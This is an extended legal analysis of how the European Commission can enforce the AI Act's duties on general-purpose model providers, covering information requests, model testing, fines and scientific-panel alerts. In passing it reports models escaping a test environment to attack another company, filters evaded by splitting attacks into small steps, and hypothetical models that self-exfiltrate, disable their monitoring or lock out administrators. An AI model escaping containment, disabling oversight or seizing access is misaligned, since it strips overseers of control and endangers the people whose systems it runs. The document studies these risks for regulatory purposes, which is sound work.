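A signatory that refuses to show its records breaks its commitment under the Code, which isn't in itself a ground for a fine. It risks a fine for the refusal alone if the AI Office has formally requested the records under Article 91. The European Commission also says in its FAQ that it expects "proactive reporting" from every provider of a model with systemic risk, signatory or not, but this expectation has less force than a commitment under the Code or a formal request.

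The Commission may want to request a company's framework even if the company has already submitted it under the Code. The submitted framework could contain a false statement, such as a claim that the company runs a test it has stopped running. It is doubtful whether the fine for misleading information covers such a statement, because Article 101 mentions misleading information alongside requests under Article 91. The Commission could remove the doubt by asking the company, under Article 91, to supply its current framework and confirm that staff follow it.

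Christoph suggested in May 2026 that the Office send requests to all signatories at the start, asking each how it keeps its commitments. This would make requests routine and expose weaknesses before companies got used to the weaknesses. It would also give the Office comparable answers, which it can't get from the frameworks because each company organises its own differently. In practice, the first binding requests followed the security incidents of July 2026.

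### When the AI Office can test a model

The text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for either of two reasons:

- *To assess compliance*, if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office therefore has to ask for information first and be able to explain what the answers left open. This ground applies to any general-purpose model.
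- *To investigate systemic risks at EU level.* This ground applies only to models with systemic risk, but it requires no earlier request for information. The Office may use it "in particular" after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the scientific panel. It could also act for other reasons, such as a serious incident report.

In both cases, the Office must first consult the AI Board, but it doesn't need the Board's approval. The Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the company before the Commission requests access, to learn about the company's internal tests, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to mitigate a risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern.

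The Office will often want to test a newer version of a model than the one the company first released. That should cause little difficulty, since the European Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. Models that the company has never released are a harder case, because the Act's definition excludes models that are still in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Commission considers that internal use can count as placing a model on the market, for example if the company needs the model to provide a service to customers in the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the incidents of July 2026 also raised doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

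### Access to the model

Ordinary software reaches a model through an application programming interface (API), which carries questions to the model and answers back. An evaluator with only a customer's access can test whether the company's filters work, but not what the model could do without them.

The Commission can demand much more. Article 2 of its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists six kinds of access. The Commission adopted the regulation on 20 July, less than two weeks before its powers began. The uses in the table are examples and are not part of the regulation.

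| Access | What an evaluator could do with it |
|---|---|
| API | Try to get round the filters, as a criminal customer would |
| Internal access | Test a version without filters, using tools that only staff have |
| Model weights | Train the model a little further to see whether it has abilities that ordinary tests miss |
| Source code | Check how the filters and monitoring work |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check that customers get the same version as the evaluator |
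| System state | Inspect and change what happens inside the model while it answers |

Access may include everything the provider's own employees can use, and more, but it must be appropriate to the aim of the evaluation. For example, the Commission would struggle to justify taking a model's weights just to find out whether a chatbot refuses certain questions.

The Commission requests access through a decision that must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. The decision may also set minimum speeds and volumes. These minimums matter because a hacking test can consist of hundreds of attempts that each run for hours. A company that allowed only a few attempts a day could make the test worthless without refusing access. The regulation also prohibits any other constraint that materially impedes the evaluation.

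The Commission may require the company to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, as far as this is necessary for the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. If the company could read the test questions, it could train the model to do well on them next time, or work out what the Office suspects. But without logs, the company will find it harder to check a result it disputes, so the evaluators should keep complete records of their own.

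The Commission can use these powers before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, so a request for access does not mean that it is accusing the developer of breaking the rules.

### Choosing the testers

The AI Office can test a model itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. The experts must meet the conditions that Article 68(2) sets for members of the scientific panel, including expertise in AI and independence from any provider (text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

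Articles 3 and 4 of the implementing regulation deal with the appointment. To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must take into account:

- shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources;
- contracts with the provider in question, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months;
- earlier appointments to carry out evaluations for the Commission.

None of these automatically excludes an expert. Automatic exclusion could make it hard to find evaluators, because Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to evaluate the most advanced models as thin, and many of those people gained their expertise by working with developers. SaferAI, for example, knows companies' frameworks well but helped to write G42's. If it did that under a contract within the period, the Commission would have to consider that work even when choosing an expert to test another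 company's model.

The Commission can find experts through an open call, and may keep a standing list of experts it can appoint without a further selection process. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts under the EU's normal procurement rules. Each expert must declare any interests, keep the company's secrets and maintain adequate information security.

A provider can object to an expert in writing, with reasons, but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the conditions. This high standard prevents a company from delaying a test with repeated weak objections. The Commission may also end an appointment if an expert's circumstances change enough to cast serious doubt on their independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

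### From "significant help" to a model test

When Company A's second model solved 45 percent of a set of hacking challenges, the company raised its threshold for "significant help" from 40 to 60 percent. Suppose the set has 300 challenges and the company released the model without further safeguards.

The AI Office informally asks Company A why the threshold moved. Company A replies that its experts "reassessed the threat". The Office can't tell from this answer whether the experts had a reason.

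Under Article 91, the Commission asks Company A for the document in which it chose 60 percent, the document's date, the evidence for the choice, and full details of the tests, all within three weeks. Company A might send a study, finished before the tests, showing that solutions to many of the challenges had appeared online and inflated the scores. That would be a good reason for a higher threshold, and the Office would only have to insist that the company put it in the framework. If the company instead sends minutes of a meeting held three days after the result, with no evidence, the Office can argue that Company A had no real tier without testing the model.

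*A gap in the answers.* The test details show that Company A gave its model only basic tools. A criminal group could build better ones, and the documents don't show how the model would perform with them. A gap like this justifies an evaluation. After the Office consults the Board, the Commission requests a version of the model without filters, the company's 300 challenges, and enough computing capacity to finish in four weeks.

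With better tools, the model solves 207 of the 300 challenges, or 69 percent. The margin of error is about five percentage points, so the model is clearly above 60 percent. The evaluators then test the version that customers use. They get it to solve 150 challenges despite its filters by splitting each attack into harmless-looking steps.

| Finding | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
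| The minutes are later than the result and give no evidence | The company did not set its tier in advance or justify it | Whether the model is dangerous |
| The model solves 69 percent with better tools | The model has passed the company's own threshold | Whether 60 percent was a sensible threshold |
| The released version solves 50 percent | The filters don't prevent the help | Which safeguards would be "appropriate" |

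Company A could still reply that its 60 percent figure assumed basic tools, and nothing in its framework would contradict this. The test would then have shown that the framework should also have specified the tools, but the Office could have proved more with the same result if the framework had been precise.

A good test result wouldn't fix the framework either. If the model had solved only 40 percent with better tools, this release would look less worrying, but "significant help" would be just as unclear for the next model. Company C has the opposite problem. Testing would confirm the company's claim that its model can't black out three countries, but wouldn't show whether the tier is too high. To challenge that tier, the Office needs Company C's written reasons, which it can obtain under Article 91.

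If a company has set no threshold, evaluators can measure what its model does but can't show that it has passed a tier. They have to choose their own point of comparison, such as the performance of skilled human hackers. Such a test fits the ground of investigating systemic risk better than that of checking compliance.

### Staff and test facilities

In June 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. More than 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, mostly people with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The next month, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit responsible for evaluations at 36 people. The two figures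 may reflect different ways of counting.

Either figure is well below the 100 that the Code's drafters wanted for the safety unit. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was facing criticism in October 2026 over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. About ten companies have the most advanced models, so 40 people would be four per company even if they did nothing else. Four people can read a framework closely and draft good questions about it, but they could hardly also run a hacking test like the one on Company A's model for each new release. The Office will therefore have to choose which models to test.

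The AI Office does have outside help. Its Lead Scientific Adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety, verification and control of AI systems. The European Commission lists model testing and evaluation among his subjects. The scientific panel has 60 members, whom the Commission can appoint as testers. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered it access to its Mythos model. The Office has also invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, with a separate contract for evaluating AI agents.

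The Commission was still building its own secure test environments in September 2026, in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the German trade site etailment, which cites Heise. The Commission gave no details of the models it would test there. Virkkunen said in October that advances in the models were making them harder to evaluate, and that good evaluations needed expertise and enough time, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. When the Commission requested information from companies, it therefore also sent them guidance on how outsiders should evaluate their models.

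These environments have to contain the model as well as protect it from theft. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of what Stan describes as a secure environment and attacked another company's systems. The AI Office would run the same risk if it switched off a model's safeguards to test how well the model can hack. It could use the internal access that the regulation allows and run the test on the developer's computers. It would then not have to store the weights, but it would have to trust the developer's security and the developer's assurance that logging was off.

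## Whether the Commission can order a framework to be changed: Articles 93 and 101

The AI Act probably doesn't let the Commission order a company to rewrite a clause in its framework. Suppose the AI Office has read Company A's minutes, tested its model and concluded that nobody can tell what "significant help" means. The Commission can make the company fix a dangerous model, accept its promise to set a clearer threshold, or fine it for assessing risk badly. Any of these may lead to a better framework, but the company would still decide what to write.

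### The article that point (a) leaves out

In the text the European Commission publishes as of 27 July 2026, Article 93(1) allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate".

| Point | What the Commission may request | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None |
| (b) | Measures to mitigate a risk | An evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level |
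| (c) | Restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it | None |

Article 53 covers documentation, copyright and cooperation with the authorities, and Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Point (a) doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the four duties on systemic risk, and didn't in 2024 either.

A company that ignores a "request" from the Commission risks a fine. But the Commission can't go into a data centre and switch a model off. Gardhouse and colleagues note that coercive measures on a member state's territory still require coordination with national authorities.

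Point (a) has odd results if read literally. It lets the Commission request that a company adopt a copyright policy, but not that the company report a serious incident or decide how much help to hackers is too much.

### Mistake or choice?

Legal commentary has said little about the omission. The Future of Life Institute's overview of the Act's enforcement rules paraphrases point (a) as a power to make providers comply with "their obligations", and Christoph describes it similarly. Wilson Sonsini refers to "corrective or risk-mitigation measures". None of them discusses whether lawmakers left out Article 55 on purpose. The Cambridge Commentary, which the Institute for Law & AI helped to produce, started in April 2026 with Chapter V of the Act, whereas Article 93 is in Chapter IX.

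Article 93(1)(a) omits Article 55, arguably by mistake. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the whole chapter on general-purpose models, including Article 55, and it would be strange to do that without letting the Commission order compliance with the chapter's most important duties. Point (b) doesn't fill the gap, because it covers mitigation measures that follow from testing a model. A company that reports its incidents three months late needs to report them faster, which is hardly a measure of that kind.

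The argument that lawmakers left Article 55 out of point (a) deliberately is somewhat stronger. If point (a) included Article 55, the Commission could order a company to mitigate systemic risks without testing anything, and the condition in point (b) would have little purpose. Article 91 also mentions documentation under "Articles 53 and 55", so lawmakers knew how to refer to both articles when they wanted to. Article 55 itself, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, opens with "In addition to the obligations listed in Articles 53 and 54", so the Act treats the two sets of duties as separate.

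Lawmakers could have corrected any mistake in point (a) in July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made targeted amendments to the Act to deal with "certain implementation challenges". They left point (a) unchanged, but this is only weak evidence of intent, because the amendments were mainly about other subjects, such as high-risk systems and sexual images made with AI.

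Whatever lawmakers meant, relying on point (a) to enforce Article 55 would be risky for the Commission. If it fined a company for ignoring such a request, the company could argue in court that the Commission had no power to make the request, and the wording of point (a) would support that argument.

### Treating the framework as documentation

The Commission might try to bring the framework under Article 53, which point (a) does cover. For example, Company A's technical documentation under Article 53 might record that its model solved 45 percent of the hacking challenges without explaining how the company interpreted that score. The Commission could then argue that the documentation is incomplete and request the explanation.

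This might produce a written threshold for one model, but it wouldn't commit the company to anything for its next model, as a framework is meant to. The company could also object that the Commission was using a documentation rule to regulate risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes Article 53's duties as general ones on transparency and copyright, and places the substantial risk-management duties in Article 55. If the Commission could demand new risk tiers under Article 53, leaving Article 55 out of point (a) would have had no effect.

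Article 53(3) also requires providers to cooperate with the Commission when it exercises its powers under the Act. The Future of Life Institute suggests that the duty to carry out a measure requested under Article 93 can be derived from this broader duty. That helps to explain why a company must comply with a valid request, but it doesn't let the Commission make requests that its other powers don't cover. Company A would have to explain its clause, as it would under Article 91, but it could still decline to change it.

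### Mitigation after a test

The AI Office's position is much stronger once it has tested the model. Company A's model solved 69 percent of the challenges with better tools, and the evaluators got the released version to solve half of them despite its filters. If the Commission concludes that this raises a serious and substantiated concern, it can use point (b). It could then send either of these requests:

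> Revise your framework so that a measurable threshold defines "significant help".

> Within four weeks, change your filters so that users can't get round them by splitting an attack into small steps. Until outside testers confirm that this works, offer the model only to customers whose identity you have checked. Apply the same safeguards to any later version of this model that solves more than 120 of the 300 challenges with the tools we used.

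Company A could object to the short request by saying that a document is not a mitigation measure, since editing a policy doesn't make a model safer. The Commission would answer that a threshold reduces risk if it triggers safeguards. That answer is fair, but the Commission can avoid the dispute by using the longer request, which asks only for safeguards and contains the threshold that the framework lacks. Company A would also struggle to call the figure of 120 arbitrary, because it is 40 percent of the challenges, which was the company's own threshold before it raised it to 60 percent.

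The longer request would probably affect the framework indirectly. If a company has just had to add safeguards that its framework didn't call for, it would have trouble denying that Measure 1.3 of the Code requires it to reassess the framework.

The Commission can't use point (b) when the tests find nothing alarming. If Company A's model had been poor at hacking, the Commission would have had no concern on which to base a request, even though the company's clause would have been just as vague. The same is true of Company C, whose only tier is a blackout in three countries. Its framework would allow a very dangerous model, but the company hasn't built one yet, so the Commission would have to wait for a worrying model and then test it. A mitigation request also covers only the risk found in the tested model, so the Office might have to start again when the company trains a new one.

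### Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model

Point (c) mentions neither an evaluation nor an infringement. As worded, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can request a mitigation such as a better filter, but not before it can request the withdrawal of the whole model. This makes sense only if "necessary and appropriate" is a demanding condition for such a drastic step. The Commission would have to explain why no milder measure would be enough, and it could hardly request the withdrawal of a model with millions of users because of two vague words in a framework.

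A limited restriction is easier to defend. If Company A can't explain why its model is safe enough for anonymous customers, the Commission could request that the company serve only identified customers until it can. A recall would do little if anyone can download a model's weights, because the company can't get the copies back.

Article 93 also doesn't specify when a company may put a withdrawn model back on the market. This is a common gap. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia. Seven had binding requirements on stopping AI systems, and none fully explained when a system may start again. The paper also describes a case in which the conditions for a model's return became clear only after it was withdrawn. On 12 June 2026, an American export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and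 Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the method of bypassing its safeguards that had prompted the directive.

The Commission could write such a condition into its request from the start. For example, it could let Company A restore normal access once the company had set a measurable threshold for hacking and shown that the model was below it. This comes close to ordering a new clause. The company would object that the Commission was using point (c) to get what point (a) doesn't allow. The Commission could answer that it was only asking for the evidence it needed to lift the restriction, and that the company could offer different evidence.

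### Promises that the Commission makes binding

The most direct way to get a framework changed is for the provider to offer a new text. Before it requests a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers commitments to mitigate that risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Article 93(3) doesn't require an evaluation first. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can settle a case by promising to change its behaviour, without a finding that it broke the law. The Commission also accepts commitments from online platforms under the DSA.

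Company A might offer this:

> From 1 January 2027, we will apply our strictest cyber safeguards to every model that solves at least 40 percent of our hacking challenges with the best tools available to us. We will put this threshold in our framework, and we will not raise it without sending the AI Office our evidence three months in advance.

Unlike a mitigation request, this covers future models. It also fits the wording of Article 93(3), which requires commitments to concern mitigation measures. A promise to apply safeguards at a fixed level qualifies, while a promise only to "clarify our framework" might not.

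The weakness of commitments is that the Commission can't impose them. Company A has to offer them, and it has little reason to do so unless it expects a worse outcome otherwise. The AI Office therefore negotiates best when it also has a worrying test result or a good case for a fine.

The Commission can also close its case in return for too little. A promise to use "appropriate thresholds", for example, would replace one vague text with another. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the Office wants to avoid confrontation. The Office should therefore read an offer as strictly as it reads a framework, and check that it includes a date, a test and a way to verify the result.

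It is unclear whether the Commission could fine a company merely for breaking a binding commitment. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", and Company A could point out that it offered the measure itself. The Commission's own implementing regulation supports this argument, because it lists requested measures and binding commitments separately. The Commission can certainly reopen its case if a company breaks its commitments. It could then fine the company for the original infringement, if it can prove one, and take the commitments into account when it sets the amount.

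### A fine for infringing Article 55

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that has infringed "the relevant provisions" of the Act, but doesn't list them. The Future of Life Institute reads the phrase as covering Articles 53 and 55, and probably also procedural duties such as notifying the Commission of a powerful model. Nothing in Article 101 suggests that it excludes Article 55. The Commission therefore seems able to fine a company for assessing its risks badly, even though it can't use Article 93(1)(a) to order the company to assess them properly.

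A fine would still put pressure on Company A to change its framework. The Commission would have to explain in its decision what was wrong with the company's risk assessment, and a company that changed nothing afterwards would risk another fine. But the Commission apparently can't charge a sum for each day the company delays. Article 101(1) only gives it the power to impose fines, although Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" once, in the sentence on how to set the amount, and the implementing regulation also uses the term.

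This is also the hardest route to prove. The Commission would have to show that the company's actual assessment fell short, not just its framework, and that the company acted intentionally or negligently. In its first year, Company A would have a decent defence if it said that nobody had told it how precise a threshold has to be. That defence would be poor once the AI Office had sent a letter asking what "significant help" meant, so the Office should put its doubts in writing early, even while the exchange is informal.

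### Taking back the benefits of the Code

The Commission could also tell Company A that it no longer regards the company as adhering to the Code on this point. It does not need its Article 93 powers to do so. The company would lose some of the "increased trust" that the Commission promised to signatories, and could expect more requests for information.

How much this matters depends on the company. One that sells to banks and governments may worry about its reputation, while Meta has accepted closer scrutiny by staying outside the Code. The AI Office also takes a risk, because the company might respond by leaving the Code. The Office would then have to formally request documents that it now receives automatically.

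### How large a fine can be

All four grounds in Article 101 could arise in a dispute over one framework.

| Ground | What Company A might have done |
|---|---|
| Infringing the Act | Released the model without working out whether its help to hackers was acceptable |
| Failing to answer a request for information, or answering it falsely | Backdated the minutes in which it chose 60 percent |
| Failing to comply with a requested measure | Left the filters as they were |
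| Withholding access to the model | Refused to provide the version without filters |

The maximum for each is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million figure is higher. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, or 7.5 percent of its turnover. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, it is €60 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts it at more than €9 billion.

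The maximum fine under Article 101 could depend on whether a developer belongs to a larger group. The article refers to the turnover of providers, which the law firm Freshfields takes to mean the turnover of the whole group. On this reading, a developer that earns €100 million a year and belongs to a group that earns €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. If only the developer's own turnover counted, the maximum would be €15 million.

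Christoph's lower maximum for withheld information or access, 1 percent or €7.5 million, probably comes from a different article. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, attributes those figures to Article 99(5), on misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems. Under the actual text, a company that hides a document requested under Article 91 faces the same maximum fine as it would for the infringement itself. If the lower figure applied, a company with a turnover of €2 billion might prefer a €20 million fine for hiding the document to a €60 million fine for what it revealed.

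### Opening, closing and reopening a case

Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission opens formal proceedings when it is considering a fine, and it can request measures before then. The regulation sets no deadline for finishing the proceedings.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case by decision. If the case began with a complaint from a company that builds products on the model, that company can comment first.

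The Commission can reopen a closed case, for instance if:

- the measures it requested have proved ineffective;
- the company has broken its binding commitments;
- the decision to close the case rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information;
- the systemic risks of the model have changed significantly.

The last of these is useful for frameworks. Suppose the Commission closes its case because Company A's model is poor at hacking, and a year later better tools make the same model good at it. The Commission can then reconsider what "significant help" means without waiting for a new model.

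### Emergency measures and their legal basis

The Commission can act faster under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, which lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also have found an infringement *prima facie*, meaning on a first look at the evidence. The power took effect when the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, but companies could already have known about it from an account of the draft by CMS, another law firm.

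The legal basis for this power in the AI Act is doubtful. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures. The Commission adopted the regulation under Article 92(6), which concerns the arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6), which allows it to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. An order that takes a product off the market is more than a procedural detail, and under Article 5(3) of the regulation the Commission makes it before those proceedings begin. The regulation's recitals don't explain the power.

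The Commission's best reply is that Article 93(1)(c) already allows it to restrict or withdraw a model where that is necessary and appropriate. If it can do that indefinitely, it can presumably do it for a few weeks. But this reply makes Article 5(3) look unnecessary for restrictions, and it doesn't support other kinds of interim measure, such as an order to change a threshold.

Basing an urgent restriction on Article 93(1)(c) would also make it easier to enforce. Article 101 provides for fines when a company fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, but doesn't mention measures under the implementing regulation. A company that ignored an order based only on Article 5(3) could therefore challenge both the order and the fine.

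Interim measures suit a case where Company A is about to release a model despite alarming test results. They are no use against the vague clause alone, because the Commission could hardly show that two words in a framework were about to cause serious damage.

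## Alerts from the scientific panel

The AI Office normally decides when to investigate a company, but the scientific panel can force it to make a decision within two weeks by sending a qualified alert. An alert has to concern a model that is dangerous or wrongly classified, so a vague framework alone probably can't justify one.

### Sixty experts

The Commission took applications for the scientific panel from 16 June to 14 September 2025 and appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. The panel first met shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August, and its members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

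The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these countries should have one to three members, if it has suitable applicants and the panel still covers the necessary subjects.

Zenner (2025), who advises a member of the European Parliament, criticised these quotas in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. He wrote that member states had pressed for them when the Commission needed their approval for the regulation. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert on the most advanced models. He wanted the Commission to use the exception and choose people who had tested such models from outside the companies.

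The Commission still found at least one person from each of the 27 member states. Of the 60 people on the list it updated in November 2026, 49 count towards the required four-fifths, one more than the minimum. The other 11 include Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code's safety chapter. Matthias Samwald, another of the chairs, is on the panel as an Austrian. Both should know what the drafters meant by a "measurable" tier.

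During their terms, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This rule covers only the term of office, whereas the rules for outside evaluators look back at least 12 months, so a former employee of a developer can join the panel. Members must declare their interests, including relevant ones of close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations. A former employee's declaration should reveal any shares they kept in the developer.

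The rules require independence from providers but not from the AI Office. The list includes an Alessandro Abate from Italy, who appears to be the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser.

Under Article 68 of the Act, the panel's tasks are to:

- alert the AI Office to possible risks from general-purpose models;
- help develop tools and methods for evaluating models, including benchmarks;
- advise on which models pose systemic risk and how to classify others;
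- help develop tools and templates;
- support national authorities that ask for help.

Alerts are only part of the panel's work. The panel could do more about vague frameworks by helping the Office write a risk tier template that every signatory could use.

### The two grounds for an alert

Article 90, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, lets the panel send an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51 for being classified as a model with systemic risk.

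The second ground covers models that the Commission has missed. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* explains that a provider may have failed to notify the Commission of a powerful model, or that nobody may have known the model qualified. For example, a company might train a model with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP that performs as well as much larger ones. An alert could lead the Commission to designate the model, and the company would then have to meet the duties in Article 55. If the company had signed the safety chapter, it would also have to write a framework. This ground does not help against a bad framework for a model that the Commission has already classified.

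For that, the panel must rely on the first ground, which requires "reason to suspect" a risk. This is a low standard of proof, since the panel doesn't have to show that the risk exists. But the risk must be concrete and identifiable, so the panel should be able to describe what the model could do and who in the EU might be harmed.

An alert must give reasons. It must also contain at least a contact point for the provider and a description of the relevant facts.

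### Thirty-one votes and two weeks

Any panel member can start preparing an alert without permission from the Commission. To send it, the panel needs a simple majority of its members, which is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. Few of the 31 are likely to specialise in the risk in question, because the panel covers subjects from cyberattacks to the measurement of computing power. The panel's rules of procedure can also allow voting by silence, which could make alerts easier to adopt because a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline.

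The panel can't demand documents from a company itself, but it can ask for the Commission's help:

1. A rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, drafts a request for information. At least a third of the members, or 20 people, must authorise it.
2. The rapporteur shows that the panel can't do the task without the information and isn't asking for more than it needs.
3. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it refuses, it must give reasons.
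4. If it agrees, the Commission can send the company a request under Article 91.
5. The rapporteur and up to two other members, called contributors, get access to the answer for a limited time.

The last step creates a problem for alerts when the best evidence is in a company's confidential documents, because only three members have read them and at least 28 others have to rely on their account. Another problem is that the Commission appoints rapporteurs, so members who begin an alert on their own initiative may need it to appoint one before they can ask for documents.

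Members also have little financial reason to start an alert. The Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so work on an alert that the Office didn't request is apparently unpaid.

Once the Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93. If it decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board. A rapporteur and two contributors from the panel then advise the Commission on the measures. If the Office decides not to act, it closes the alert.

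The Office can easily extend its two-week deadline. It may ask for more information before it decides, and the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel has answered. Suppose the panel sends an alert on 1 March 2027. The Office asks a question on 12 March and gets the answer on 19 March, so its deadline moves from 15 March to 2 April. The regulation doesn't limit how often the Office can ask for more information.

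Under Article 90, the European Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so its *Recital 163* goes too far in describing alerts as warnings that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". The regulation doesn't require the Office to explain why it closed an alert, although the Office must explain why it refused a request for information. Still, the Office can't leave an alert unanswered for a year, as it could a letter from professors.

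### Three cases

*A framework with no measurable tier.* Company D, also invented, writes in its framework that it "takes loss of control seriously and will respond as the evidence develops". The Code requires a tier for this risk, but the framework sets none. The panel could easily explain this flaw, but it probably couldn't send an alert about it, because Article 90 covers risks posed by a *model*, and the framework would be just as flawed if Company D's model had very limited capabilities.

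The missing tier in Company D's framework doesn't show what its present model can do. The best argument for an alert is that a company with no tier won't notice when its model becomes dangerous, which is a good reason to worry about Company D's future models. But if a missing tier were enough, the panel could send alerts about most of the industry, and the word "concrete" would exclude very little. Panel members may also have read only the public summary, and the unredacted framework could contain the tier.

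The panel could still send the AI Office a recommendation on how to measure loss of control. If the panel needed companies' internal thresholds for that work, 20 members could back a request for them.

*The same gap, with evidence about the model.* A university now publishes tests of Company D's released model. The panel could write:

> In 12 of 50 tests, Company D's model copied itself to an outside server without permission. In 9 of those 12, it also switched off the software that was monitoring it. About 3,000 companies in 20 member states let this model manage their computer systems. Company D's published framework sets no threshold for adding safeguards against such behaviour. We suspect the model poses a risk of loss of control across the EU.

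This could support an alert. It identifies a model and describes what the model did, and the risk concerns the EU as a whole because of the number of customers. Company D could object that the university gave the model unusual instructions or that customers have better monitoring. Both objections would be worth examining in an evaluation, but they don't remove the reason for suspicion.

The sentence about the framework makes the alert more urgent, because it suggests that Company D has no plan for the problem. But the alert would still be valid without that sentence. If the panel instead deleted the sentences about the tests and the customers, the alert would again be only a complaint about a document.

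The panel could also send an alert about a company with a well-written framework. Suppose Company E has a measurable tier for loss of control and concluded that its model was far below it. Then the model, while managing a hospital group's network, locks out the administrators and keeps restoring its own access for six hours. The incident might show that Company E's tier measures the wrong thing.

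The panel would have to show that the incident could happen again, and not only at this hospital group. If the group had given the model far more control than Company E allows, and nobody else does that, the risk may not be at Union level. If Company E has already fixed the cause, the panel might be too late, since Article 90 covers a risk that a model "poses" now. The AI Office may also already know about the incident, because signatories must report serious incidents within days. The alert would then mainly add a deadline and the judgment of at least 31 experts.

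### Complaints and whistleblowers

The Commission opened three other channels around the time its powers began. It promises to treat what it receives through them as confidential.

| Channel | Who can use it | What they report | Use against a vague framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | The scientific panel | A dangerous model, or one that should be classified as posing systemic risk | Only alongside evidence about a model |
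| Downstream complaint (Article 89) | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model | An infringement by the model's provider | Possible, but they rarely see the full framework |
| Whistleblower tool | People who work with providers | A possible violation of the Act | Strongest, if they have internal documents |
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | An infringement by the provider of an AI system that the AI Office supervises | Weak, since it is for systems, not models |

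The three newer channels are for reporting infringements, so people who use them don't have to show that a model is dangerous. A vague framework isn't itself an infringement of the Act but may be a sign of one. The most useful informant would be an employee of the fictional Company A who sent the AI Office minutes showing that the company raised its hacking threshold after seeing the test result. The Commission would then know which document to request under Article 91.

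A downstream company is more likely to notice a problem with the model. Suppose a bank builds an assistant on Company A's model and finds that a small change to its instructions gets the model to write working attack software. The bank can report the behaviour and argue that Company A failed to mitigate the risk. Unlike a whistleblower, it also has a right to comment before the Commission closes any proceedings its complaint started. But the bank may be reluctant to complain because its own product depends on Company A's model.

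The complaint tool is open to the public but covers a narrower subject. The European Commission describes it as a way to report providers of AI *systems*, such as a chatbot offered by the company that made the underlying model. Someone could use it to report that a chatbot doesn't tell users they are talking to a machine, but it isn't meant for complaints about the company's risk tiers.

The Commission's announcement set no deadline for acting on reports through these channels. The Office can therefore put aside a well-documented whistleblower report more easily than an alert, even though the report is better evidence against a bad framework.

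### Advice, but no public alert

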